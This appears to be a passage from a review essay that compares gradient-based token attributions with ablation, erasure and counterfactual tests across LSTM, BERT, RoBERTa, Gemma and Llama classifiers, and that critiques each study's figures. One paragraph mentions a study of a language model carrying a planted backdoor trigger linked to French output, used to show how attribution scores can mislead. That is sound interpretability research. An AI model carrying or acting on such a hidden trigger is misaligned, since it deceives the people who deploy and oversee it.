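The choice of baseline matters far more. For single tokens in IMDB, precision is 0.28 with padding tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.99 with mask tokens. The mask token is usually the best of the three, though padding does better on single tokens in SST2 (0.79 against 0.71). With the mask baseline, differentiating the final probability instead of the raw score before it lowers precision in every setting, for instance from 0.69 to 0.27 on single tokens in Toxicity. Even the best version scores well below the gradient norm on most shortcuts.

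The test also included one ablation-based method, LIME, which replaces random subsets of a text's words with the unknown-word token, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. With 3,000 variants per text, LIME scores 0.98 to 1.00 on BERT's single-token shortcuts but only 0.59 to 0.88 on the two-token ones. The gradient norm scores at least 0.1 higher than LIME on every two-token shortcut. If Bastings and colleagues had used LIME's scores as the ground truth, they would have penalized the gradient norm for finding tokens that LIME missed.

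Replacing words with the mask token instead of the unknown-word token lowers LIME's precision in most settings. For the token-in-context shortcut on SST2, precision falls from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier's fine-tuning data included the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

### A conflicting result with "dragon" and "lizard"

Gradients did far worse in another planted-word test from about the same time. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, took 30% of the SST training examples and added "dragon" to the positive reviews and "lizard" to the negative ones. In the fine-tuned BERT, plain gradients ranked the planted word first in only 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

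Pezeshkpour and colleagues had averaged the components of each attribution vector because they wanted signed scores. Bastings and colleagues blame the poor result on this averaging, but it can only be part of the explanation. Their own averaged gradients reached a precision of 0.41 to 0.43 on single tokens in SST2, more than three times as high as the earlier result. For integrated gradients, averaging shouldn't change how tokens are ranked, because the average of the components is the usual dot product divided by the number of dimensions.

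The planted words may better explain the rest of the gap. "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so the classifier could predict the label from the rest of the review and rely little on "dragon". Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report checking whether the classifier relied on the planted words, so some of those low rankings may have been correct. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the label independently of the review's sentiment.

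### How far the BERT result reaches

Each precision figure comes from a single training run. The gradient norm did well on nine separately fine-tuned BERT models, so its overall success is unlikely to be luck. But luck could easily explain smaller differences, such as gradient times input scoring 0.29 on one dataset and 0.59 on another, especially if the sign of the score depends on the embedding the new token happened to have after training.

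The planted tokens were new to BERT's vocabulary, so the model learned about them only during fine-tuning. A word like "great" already has an embedding shaped by pretraining, and its effect on the label depends on the words around it. The planted rules also had no exceptions and appeared in a sixth of the data. A classifier may well be unusually sensitive at the position of such a token, which would make the token easy to find with the gradient norm. The tests covered only two-class problems in English, and Filippova and Ebert recommend the gradient norm only for BERT classifiers that take a single text as input.

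For the two-token rules, test accuracy also doesn't show that a classifier learned the whole rule, because every text in the synthetic test sets contains both tokens. A classifier that used only whichever of "zeroa" and "onea" came first would still score 100% on ordered pairs. The training texts with only one of the tokens should have discouraged this, but Bastings and colleagues don't report accuracy on such texts. If the LSTM had learned only half of a rule, finding only one token would be the correct result for the gradient norm, and a precision of 0.5 would understate its faithfulness. Results from other methods make this unlikely in most settings. On the LSTM, gradient times input has a precision of 0.81 to 0.92 on ordered pairs, and LIME with deletion reaches 0.96 for token in context on Toxicity, which means that deleting either token affected the output.

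Like the older studies, the test cannot separate the effects of architecture and pretraining, and its models also differ in size. The BERT model was pretrained and had 109 million parameters, while the LSTM had 5.4 million and only its word vectors were pretrained. The test did not include an untrained transformer or a BERT model from before fine-tuning.

Success on planted words also doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. When the planted label matches the review's own sentiment, the two cues are redundant, like "great" and "superb" earlier, so removing "onea" may hardly change the output. The planted labels are random, so they should match the sentiment in about half of the texts. Bastings and colleagues also tested texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label. Removing a shortcut token should make a clear difference there, but the results for the methods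 they compared were very similar. They didn't measure how well those methods predicted leave-one-out effects on either set.

### Planted cues in newer models

Ablation misses cues in this way in larger language models. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models prompts with several worked examples, only one of which showed which rule to apply. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters", but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" fits only the first. A good attribution should rank the decisive example among the top two.

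Removing each example in turn was generally the best method, but it often failed as well. On one task, it ranked the decisive example in the top two only 58% of the time for the smallest Gemma model. Without that example, the model used a default rule. When that rule was the correct one, the model was still right 98% of the time, so the removal had no visible effect.

Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm tended to do best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. This fits the BERT result, although here the cue is a whole example and the models predict the next token. But gradient methods tended to get worse as the models got larger, and no method worked well on three of the tasks. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models so that they could solve the tasks, and report that their conclusions were broadly the same before and after. This does not support the idea that fine-tuning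 itself makes gradients faithful.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested shortcuts made of ordinary words in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, objecting that earlier studies had used only extreme shortcuts. They tied one actor's name to positive film reviews and another's to negative ones, in as little as 0.1% of the training data. With names in 0.3% of the reviews, swapping in the misleading actor reduced a GPT-2 classifier's accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. The classifier clearly used the names, yet integrated gradients separated them from random names less well than LIME did. Wrong signs can't explain this, because Eshuijs and colleagues ranked attributions by absolute value. They didn't test the gradient norm, which leaves open whether its success on BERT extends to subtler shortcuts made of familiar words.

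*DBR* (2025), a method for reducing a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, picks out shortcut words by the L2 norm of the integrated-gradients vector instead of the sum of its components. Like the gradient norm, this keeps positive and negative components from cancelling out. The variant may be worth trying, but Bastings and colleagues did not test it, so its precision on planted tokens is unknown.

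Two recent papers apply gradients to features extracted from a language model with sparse autoencoders (networks that split an internal vector into many features). *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a model with a planted trigger linked to French output. In the late layers, a feature can get a high gradient score because it helps produce the French text, even though changing the feature doesn't control the planted behaviour.

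*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares several attribution methods, including integrated gradients and gradient times input, with the measured effects of intervening on features. The methods agreed with one another far better than they agreed with the measured effects. They scored 0.79 at detecting sentiment that the experimenters had inserted into a text, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.52 on deletions. Planted-shortcut tests involve only insertions, so a method could pass them all and still fail to show that a prediction depended on a word being absent.

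## How closely gradients and ablations agree on ordinary text

Ordinary text has no planted answer showing which words matter to the model, so researchers check gradient scores by changing words and measuring how the model's output changes. Studies of LSTM classifiers, fine-tuned BERT models and larger language models have produced conflicting results. Much of the conflict arises because the studies define gradient scores and ablations differently.

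### Gradients and leave-one-out in LSTM classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTMs with attention on twelve tasks, including classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records. To test whether attention weights explain predictions, they compared the weights with a gradient score and with leave-one-out, and also compared those two scores with each other.

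Their gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input. They differentiate with respect to the vocabulary entry that selects a word, which by the chain rule gives the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. Their leave-one-out score is how much the output probabilities change when they remove a word. One slight difference between the methods is that the gradients hold the attention weights fixed, while leave-one-out recomputes them for the shorter text.

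They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, gradients' tau with leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than attention's. The paper gives this margin but not the underlying values, so they have to be estimated. Attention's tau with leave-one-out averages about 0.29 over the twelve tasks, so gradients' tau would be around 0.5. Adding the reported margin of about 0.25 to attention's average tau with gradients, 0.32, gives a second estimate of 0.57. At a tau of 0.5, the two scores put three out of four word pairs in the same order.

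The one exception was SNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gradients had no clear advantage over attention there, but they may still have agreed reasonably well with leave-one-out, since attention's tau with leave-one-out was about 0.44, among its highest.

Later accounts make the agreement sound closer than this. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace's paper, says gradients and leave-one-out "correlate well with each other", which is too strong if they disagree on a quarter of word pairs. Some researchers have since used gradients as a standard for judging other explanations, although Jain and Wallace warn against treating either measure as ground truth. Still, gradients tracked ablation moderately well on these LSTMs, so the result doesn't support the claim that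 they failed on recurrent networks.

The agreement on important words could also be higher than 0.5. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) argues that Kendall's tau is often misleading because the order of the low-ranked words adds a lot of noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness, but argue that noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much as it lowered attention's agreement with either. This is a reasonable defence of their conclusion about attention, but noise could still have lowered all three figures.

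### One erasure test on three architectures

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* ran the same erasure test on BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. Atanasova and colleagues replaced the highest-scored 10% of tokens with a mask token, then 20%, and so on to 100%, and measured the area under the resulting performance curve. A lower area is better because it means performance fell sooner. The table shows their results for three scores, averaged over five training runs. Their version of leave-one-out replaces one token at a time with zeros.

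| Dataset | Model | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Leave-one-out | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | BERT | 38.0 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| | CNN | 34.2 | 47.1 | 54.3 | |
| | LSTM | 38.3 | 49.5 | 54.7 | |
| Movie reviews | BERT | 49.1 | 64.5 | 69.0 | 49.3 |
| | CNN | 49.0 | 62.1 | 59.9 | |
| | LSTM | 36.2 | 43.6 | 45.0 | |
| Tweets | BERT | 39.3 | 55.5 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
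| | CNN | 35.7 | 64.5 | 61.2 | |
| | LSTM | 37.2 | 48.7 | 48.7 | |

The gradient norm does much better than random order on sentence pairs and tweets in all three architectures. BERT has no advantage over the LSTM on either dataset. On movie reviews, which average more than 800 tokens, the gradient norm does no better than random order in BERT, and its standard deviation across training runs is about 9 points.

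The LSTM's score of 36.2 on movie reviews probably isn't the success it appears to be. The model's F1 score (a measure of classification performance, with a maximum of 1) was only 0.57 on complete reviews, against 0.86 for BERT, so its curve starts much lower. The study gives one random-order figure per dataset instead of one per model. Every LSTM score on movie reviews beats that figure, even the one for leave-one-out, so it is probably too high to serve as a baseline for the LSTM.

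Atanasova and colleagues also tried a version of gradient times input that takes the L2 norm of the componentwise products of gradient and embedding instead of their sum. On sentence pairs, this reduced the area for BERT from 57.0 to 37.1, about the same as for the gradient norm. The LSTM also improved, from 49.5 to 38.0. The summed scores therefore do worse because positive and negative products can cancel, not because the gradient is multiplied by the embedding. The planted-word tests also suggested this for BERT, but the LSTM did well with signed scores in those tests, unlike on ordinary text.

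Leave-one-out does surprisingly badly in this test, and on movie reviews it does far worse in BERT than random order. It is itself an ablation measure, and its signed scores should give it an advantage, because masking the words that support a label is the quickest way to change the prediction. One possible reason is that removing any single word from an 800-word review may barely change the output, so the scores may be mostly noise. Another is that the leave-one-out scores use zeros while the test uses mask tokens. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, the gradient norm agrees with the effect of masking many words together in this test, while leave-one-out does not, even though it is also a kind of ablation.

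Ablation-based scores did better on a different test in the same study, which used the scores for each class to predict the model's confidence. For BERT on sentence pairs, in a sample balanced across confidence levels, Shapley value sampling, which averages a word's effect over many random ablations, had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.22 for leave-one-out, 0.26 for the gradient norm and 0.28 for random scores. Saturation would produce this pattern, since high confidence can shrink all of a text's gradients together.

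Atanasova and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may work worse on large, complex architectures such as transformers than on small ones such as their CNN, and *Enjoy the Salience* summarises earlier comparisons similarly. The CNN had the best faithfulness scores for seven of nine methods. But its F1 score on complete sentence pairs was 0.77, against BERT's 0.89, which would tend to shrink the area under its curve and so improve its faithfulness score even if the attributions were equally good. If complexity were the problem, BERT should also do clearly worse than the LSTM, but the gradient norm works about equally well on both for sentence pairs.

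### Evidence against gradients in fine-tuned transformers

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues found that attribution methods agree much less with one another on a transformer than on an LSTM. They measured agreement between five attribution methods using Kendall's tau, on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they fine-tuned for each task. They trained three copies of each model and took 500 test examples from each of five datasets.

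The five methods do not include the gradient norm or leave-one-out, so the closest comparison is between integrated gradients and LIME, which is based on ablation. On IMDb film reviews, tau between the two was 0.65 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On SST-2, the film-review sentences from the planted-word tests, it was 0.50 and 0.29. On the other three datasets, which contain sentence pairs, it was lower for DistilBERT by 0.07 to 0.15. If gradients were more faithful in BERT-style models, and LIME measured ablation effects well, tau should have been higher for DistilBERT.

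But in DistilBERT, attribution methods can disagree even when neither removes any words. Neely and colleagues also tested Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which scores each input by how far the network's activations differ from those on a reference input. On SST-2, the tau between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

All five methods produce signed scores, and Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for methods that needed one. With that baseline, integrated gradients had also missed most of the single planted tokens in IMDB reviews for BERT. The low agreement therefore fits the planted-word results for signed scores in BERT, but it gives little information about the gradient norm.

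A low tau can also overstate how much two explanations differ. In Neely and colleagues' example, "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", most of the methods highlight roughly the same words, but the average tau between them is 0.01. This supports the earlier objection about low-ranked words. But they got similar results with Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than their order and should be less sensitive to how unimportant words are ranked. They conclude that researchers should stop using agreement with other methods to evaluate attention-based explanations.

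*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) presents a stronger challenge to the gradient norm, using a method called ALTI that needs no gradients. In each layer, ALTI splits every token's new vector into parts, one from each token in the layer's input, and gives a larger share to parts that lie closer to the full vector. Multiplying these shares across layers gives each input word's contribution to the final vector that the classification layer uses.

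ALTI did better than every gradient score on fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The main test was comprehensiveness, averaged over deletions of up to half of the tokens. On BERT, ALTI scored 0.32 against the gradient norm's 0.20 for SST-2, 0.31 against 0.19 for IMDB, and 0.26 against 0.08 for Yelp business reviews. ALTI's comprehensiveness was 58% higher than that of the L2 norm of integrated gradients, the best gradient score on average.

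Another method finds words whose removal matters more, so the gradient norm misses some important words. It still has some value. Attention rollout, which multiplies raw attention weights through the layers, scored only 0.07 on SST-2, though on Yelp the gradient norm was barely ahead of rollout. Ferrando and colleagues observe that gradient methods become less accurate on longer texts, which matches the diagnostic study's result for BERT on movie reviews.

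On SST-2, two unsigned versions of gradient times input scored 0.20 and 0.21 for BERT, about the same as the gradient norm. This is further evidence that the problem is the signed sum.

ALTI does well, but it ignores the classification layer, so its scores are the same for every class. Like the gradient norm, it can't distinguish words that support a label from words that count against it.

### Rewriting the words instead of removing them

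One way to avoid unnatural inputs is to have another language model replace the important words with new ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used this approach with Gemma-2b, an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each classification dataset and also tested an off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions.

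The test masks the top 10% of tokens according to an attribution, then has an editor model fill the gaps so that the text fits a different label. If Gemma's prediction doesn't change, the test masks another 10%, up to half the text. The editor should need to change fewer tokens when the attribution is better.

On SST-2 and IMDB, the gradient norm did best in fine-tuned Gemma. The table shows the average percentage of tokens that had to change, using 200 examples per dataset and one of the three editors, the smaller of two Pythia models.

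| Attribution | SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 |
| Leave-one-out (zero vector) | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

This is some of the best evidence that the gradient norm and leave-one-out pick words that are similarly useful in a fine-tuned transformer, although the averages don't show whether they pick the same ones. As in BERT, gradient times input did worse than the norm, so the pattern extends to a different kind of transformer. Integrated gradients did no better than random, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps along the path, which may be too few.

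KernelSHAP, which fits a linear model to the effects of random ablations, did no better than random either, so an ablation-based score can fail in a model where leave-one-out works.

On AG-News, a dataset with four news categories, leave-one-out was the best method with two editors and second best with the third. The differences were small, and with GPT-J, the largest editor, the gradient norm performed about the same as random. The 50% limit may hide differences, because every text whose label never changed counts as 50%, however close the editor came to changing it.

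Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the ranking of attribution methods depends on what replaces the tokens. The ranking stayed consistent between editors but changed substantially when the researchers deleted tokens or replaced them with fixed ones. For fine-tuned Gemma, the average scores of the six methods give correlations between editors of 0.89 to 1.00 on SST-2, 0.93 to 0.99 on IMDB and 0.61 to 0.89 on AG-News. With only six methods, one or two swaps in the ranking can change a correlation noticeably.

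Simple attribution methods were generally less effective in the instruction-tuned model. That model had general instruction training and classified the texts without any examples, while the other was the raw Gemma model fine-tuned on a single dataset. Because the models differ in more than task-specific training, this result doesn't show that fine-tuning made gradients faithful.

### How the replacement operator changes the result

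Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how unusual the altered texts were for each model. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. When they replaced important tokens in SST-2 with mask tokens, 93% to 98% of the texts were out of distribution for the instruction-tuned model, depending on the attribution method. When they used the editor models instead, at most 11% were.

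For the fine-tuned model, no replacement put more than 2.3% of sentences above the threshold. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to such changes. But with mask tokens, only 0.0% to 0.5% of sentences exceeded the threshold, compared with 1% of the original sentences, by definition. Sentences full of mask tokens are unlikely to be more normal than the originals. A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning on labels made the model's likelihoods a poor test of whether a text is normal.

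For the instruction-tuned model, the share of texts that deletion put out of distribution also depended on which tokens the attribution method selected. It was 20% when the tokens ranked highest by gradient norm were deleted, compared with 81% for KernelSHAP. An attribution method can therefore score well in a deletion test by selecting words whose removal breaks the sentence, whether or not those words are evidence for the label.

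Basu and Chakraborty (2026) evaluate this dependence in *ICE*. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other examples, an operator they call retrieval infill. They repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserve less of the original prediction than the highest-scoring tokens do, so a useless attribution should score about 50%.

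One example is the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", from which attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", and the model's score for "positive" falls only from 0.78 to 0.72. With retrieval infill, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score falls to 0.61. The same two words have a win rate of 92% with deletion and 68% with retrieval infill.

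Switching the operator between deletion and infill moved attention's win rate across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of the 28 combinations of seven language models and four English datasets. The largest change was for Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention's win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with infill. For the same model and dataset, the win rate for gradients was about 83% or 84% with both operators.

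Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, but infill gave higher win rates on long reviews for most models, possibly because deleting 80% of a long review leaves text very unlike a review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both operators and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, but two operators can also agree because they share a bias. Both of these operators destroy most of the text, which is a much larger change than removing one word.

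One could also fine-tune the model on partly masked text, so that masks are no longer unfamiliar, but this changes the model under test.

### Plain gradients in larger decoder models

*ICE* tests decoders, which read text from left to right, and gradients often do badly in them. With deletion, gradients had a win rate below 50% in 14 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 4 of 28 for attention. On SST-2, gradients beat chance in only two of the seven models. In the worst cases, they gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence, such as "a", and low scores to words such as "gorgeous".

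The results vary widely between tasks within the same model. In Llama 3.1, gradients had a win rate of 97% on sentence pairs and 46% on SST-2. GPT-2 had the reverse pattern, with 30% on sentence pairs and 56% on SST-2. These results don't support a general claim that gradients work or fail in decoders.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, found that plain gradients were close to useless in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their own method sends a vector for the predicted token backwards through a simplified version of the network. They tested it and several older methods by replacing tokens with zero vectors. *Disruption* is the probability the model still gives the correct next token after they ablate the highest-scored tokens. *Recovery* is that probability when they keep only those tokens. Both are averaged over different numbers of ablated or kept tokens. The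 table gives recovery minus disruption, so higher is better.

| Attribution | Factual completion | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

This is almost the reverse of the order in fine-tuned Gemma on SST-2 and IMDB, where the gradient norm was best and integrated gradients did no better than random. Ye and colleagues also found that the norm was among the better gradient methods in larger models, although in a search for a decisive example in a prompt. In Ferrando and colleagues' tests on BERT, the two methods were closer, and the L2 norm of integrated gradients had slightly higher comprehensiveness than the gradient norm. Here, integrated gradients beat plain gradients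 on all three datasets, as one would expect if saturation were the main problem.

The choice of ablation may explain part of the difference. Gradient times input estimates the effect of replacing a token with zeros, so that ablation could favour scores that take a zero baseline into account. This would fit the results for questions about a passage, where multiplying by the input raised the score from −3.3 to 29.2, but not the results for the other two datasets, where it made little difference. The model also had instruction training instead of task-specific fine-tuning, and it predicted a token from a large vocabulary instead of choosing between two classes. Any of these differences could matter, and the experiment doesn't isolate them.

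### Where gradients agree with ablation

Of the studies in this section, only Jain and Wallace directly correlated a gradient score with leave-one-out, and they used LSTMs. The evidence for fine-tuned BERT comes mainly from erasure tests, in which a gradient ranking can do well without matching the effects of removing single words. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Model | Attribution | Ablation | Metric | Result |
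|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (Jain and Wallace) | Absolute gradient times input | Removing one word | Kendall's tau | Moderate agreement, estimated at 0.5 to 0.6 on average |
| BERT (Atanasova and colleagues) | Gradient norm | Masking 0% to 100% of tokens | Area under performance curve | Much better than random on sentence pairs and tweets, no better on movie reviews |
| BERT (Atanasova and colleagues) | Gradient times input | Masking 0% to 100% of tokens | Area under performance curve | Close to random on two datasets, worse on movie reviews |
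| LSTM (Atanasova and colleagues) | Gradient norm | Masking 0% to 100% of tokens | Area under performance curve | Similar to BERT on sentence pairs and tweets |
| BiLSTM (Neely and colleagues) | Integrated gradients | Masking random subsets (LIME) | Kendall's tau | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| DistilBERT (Neely and colleagues) | Integrated gradients | Masking random subsets (LIME) | Kendall's tau | 0.11 to 0.29 |
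| BERT (Ferrando and colleagues) | Gradient norm | Deleting up to half of the tokens | Comprehensiveness | 0.08 to 0.28, against 0.26 to 0.37 for ALTI |
| Gemma-2b, fine-tuned (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh) | Gradient norm | Rewriting with an editor model | Share of tokens masked to change the label | 29% to 36% on SST-2 and IMDB, against 43% to 46% for random; close to random on AG-News |
| Seven decoder models (Basu and Chakraborty) | Gradient | Deleting all but the top 20% of tokens | Win rate against random tokens | Below 50% in 14 of 28 cases, but as high as 97% |
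| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Jantsch and colleagues) | Gradient | Replacing tokens with zero vectors | Recovery minus disruption | Close to random on all three datasets |

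## Whether masked fine-tuning improves the gradients or only the test

In an erasure test, a classifier has to label heavily masked texts, which ordinary fine-tuning never includes. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, therefore fine-tuned RoBERTa on partly masked texts. Gradient attributions then scored much higher than they had in an earlier test of the same base model. The training may have made the gradients more faithful, or the earlier test may have scored them too low. The results don't show which, because both the model and the test changed.

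### How a good attribution can fail

Pretraining usually masks only 12% to 15% of a BERT-style model's input tokens, whereas an erasure test masks up to 100%. Fine-tuning may also make the model worse at handling mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues gave ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa models texts made up entirely of mask tokens. Such a text contains no information except its length, so a good classifier would pick the most common class, but the models did worse than that.

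*Robust Infidelity* gives an example of how this can lower an attribution's score. A classifier was 99% confident that "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a film review, was positive. Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and replacing them with the unknown-word token lowered the confidence to 72%. Replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 95%. The prediction never changed, so a test based on when it changes gives this attribution the worst possible score, even though its top three words had the largest effect.

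Comparing against random masking only partly solves the problem. If masking any few words makes the output collapse, random masking changes the output almost as much as masking the important words does, and the gap between the two curves shrinks.

The same paper measured how far masking moves a text's internal representation in BERT and RoBERTa. The average representation moved further from that of the original texts as more tokens were masked. In SST-2, where samples averaged 12 tokens, masking two was enough to move texts far outside the cluster of originals in a two-dimensional projection. Such projections distort distances, but similarities computed in all 768 dimensions also fell.

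### Retraining after each round of masking

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new classifier at every step. Its test, Recursive ROAR, works like this:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on complete texts and compute attributions for each text's correct label.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in every text, including the training texts.
3. Fine-tune a new classifier on the masked texts, use it to recompute the attributions, and mask another 10%.
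4. Continue until every token is masked, then repeat the whole procedure with randomly chosen tokens.

Recomputing the attributions handles redundant words such as "great" and "superb", because the second should get a high score once the first is removed.

The summary score divides the area between the two performance curves by the area that an attribution would achieve if its first masks removed everything useful:

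$$\text{score}=\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

Here $r$ is the share of tokens masked, $p(r)$ is performance when the tokens are chosen by attribution, and $b(r)$ is performance when they are chosen at random. As before, 0% is chance level.

The table shows the scores for a BiLSTM with attention and for RoBERTa-base, averaged over five training runs. Anemia and Diabetes contain long hospital records. The three bAbI datasets contain artificial passages with questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences.

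| Dataset | Gradient norm, BiLSTM | Gradient norm, RoBERTa | Gradient times input, BiLSTM | Gradient times input, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 18.6 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 25.4 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −10.7 | 41.0 |
| Anemia | 1.0 | 18.2 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Diabetes | 57.4 | 57.9 | 33.7 | 53.4 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.1 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 48.1 |
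| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 53.9 | 22.4 |

On the two sentiment datasets, which contain ordinary film reviews, the gradient norm is close to useless in the BiLSTM and clearly better than chance in RoBERTa, while gradient times input does better in the BiLSTM. The planted-word tests showed the same reversal. The film-review results are some of the clearest evidence that gradient norms did badly on recurrent networks.

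But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On bAbI-3, the norm scores 73.0% in the BiLSTM and 34.0% in RoBERTa, and on Diabetes the two are level. The paper concludes that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. The BiLSTM's accuracy on bAbI-3 was only 60%, compared with 81% for RoBERTa, so part of the variation may come from how well the classifiers learned the tasks.

Recursive ROAR also leaks the label. It computes attributions for the correct label, so the mask positions depend on that label. Suppose "bad" gets a high attribution for the negative label. The test then masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, such as "not bad at all". In the masked training data, "bad" now indicates a positive review, and the next classifier can learn this.

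The paper describes a more extreme case with "and", which it says correlates slightly with positive reviews. If an attribution selects every "and" for masking in positive reviews but none in negative ones, any review that still contains "and" must be negative. The classifier may then do better with less information. Something like this seems to have happened on bAbI-3, where RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at 60% masking. Integrated gradients scored −27.9% there, far below chance.

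The paper keeps the correct label because using the predicted label would make the faithfulness score depend on the classifier's accuracy. It argues that leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. That seems right, since leakage raises the attribution's performance curve and does not affect the random curve. Recursive ROAR scores are therefore likely to be too low, by an unknown amount.

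### Masked fine-tuning step by step

Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing one classifier for every level of masking in advance.

In each training batch, half of the texts stay complete. For each text in the other half, the program draws a masking rate uniformly between 0% and 100% and masks each token with that probability. The validation set, which is used to choose which training epoch to keep, contains each text twice, once complete and once randomly masked.

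The next step is to check whether the masked test inputs are in distribution, because the masks in training are random, whereas those in the test cover the words that the attribution ranks as most informative. The check, called MaSF, comes from computer vision. It runs the masked and unmasked validation texts through the model and, after each layer normalisation, records the largest value of each embedding dimension across the text. These values form a reference distribution for each dimension. MaSF then measures how extreme each test text's values are relative to these distributions and combines the results into one p-value for the whole test set. A p-value below 5% indicates that some of the texts are out of distribution.

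The erasure test follows Recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the attributions on the masked text with the same classifier, masks another 10%, and repeats this until every token is masked.

Masked texts passed the check consistently after masked fine-tuning but not after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning did comparatively well on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Madsen and colleagues suspect that its training set of 7,542 examples was too small for RoBERTa to forget the mask token completely.

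Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a statistical test can reject the claim that inputs are in distribution but never prove it. The check can also raise false alarms. After masked fine-tuning, fully masked texts failed it on a few datasets, including bAbI-2, although the models handled them as well as one could expect. They probably failed because very few of the reference texts were fully masked.

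When Madsen and colleagues masked half the training texts, RoBERTa performed no worse on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many epochs. Some runs of the large model failed to converge on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3. When they masked all the training texts, performance on complete texts fell.

### Higher scores for every gradient method

Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on 16 classification datasets, with five training runs for each. They compared nine attribution measures. Two were the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient, and six were the signed and absolute versions of gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out. The ninth was a beam search for the masking order that hurts performance most, but it took too much computing time on the longest texts.

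Eight of the datasets also have Recursive ROAR scores. The table compares the two tests for RoBERTa-base, where "masked" means masked fine-tuning. It uses the L2 gradient norm and the absolute versions of the other measures. Leave-one-out has no Recursive ROAR scores.

| Dataset | Gradient norm, ROAR | Gradient norm, masked | Gradient times input, ROAR | Gradient times input, masked | Integrated gradients, ROAR | Integrated gradients, masked | Leave-one-out, masked |
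|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 26.1 | 40.4 | 18.6 | 23.5 | 32.9 | 45.3 | 54.9 |
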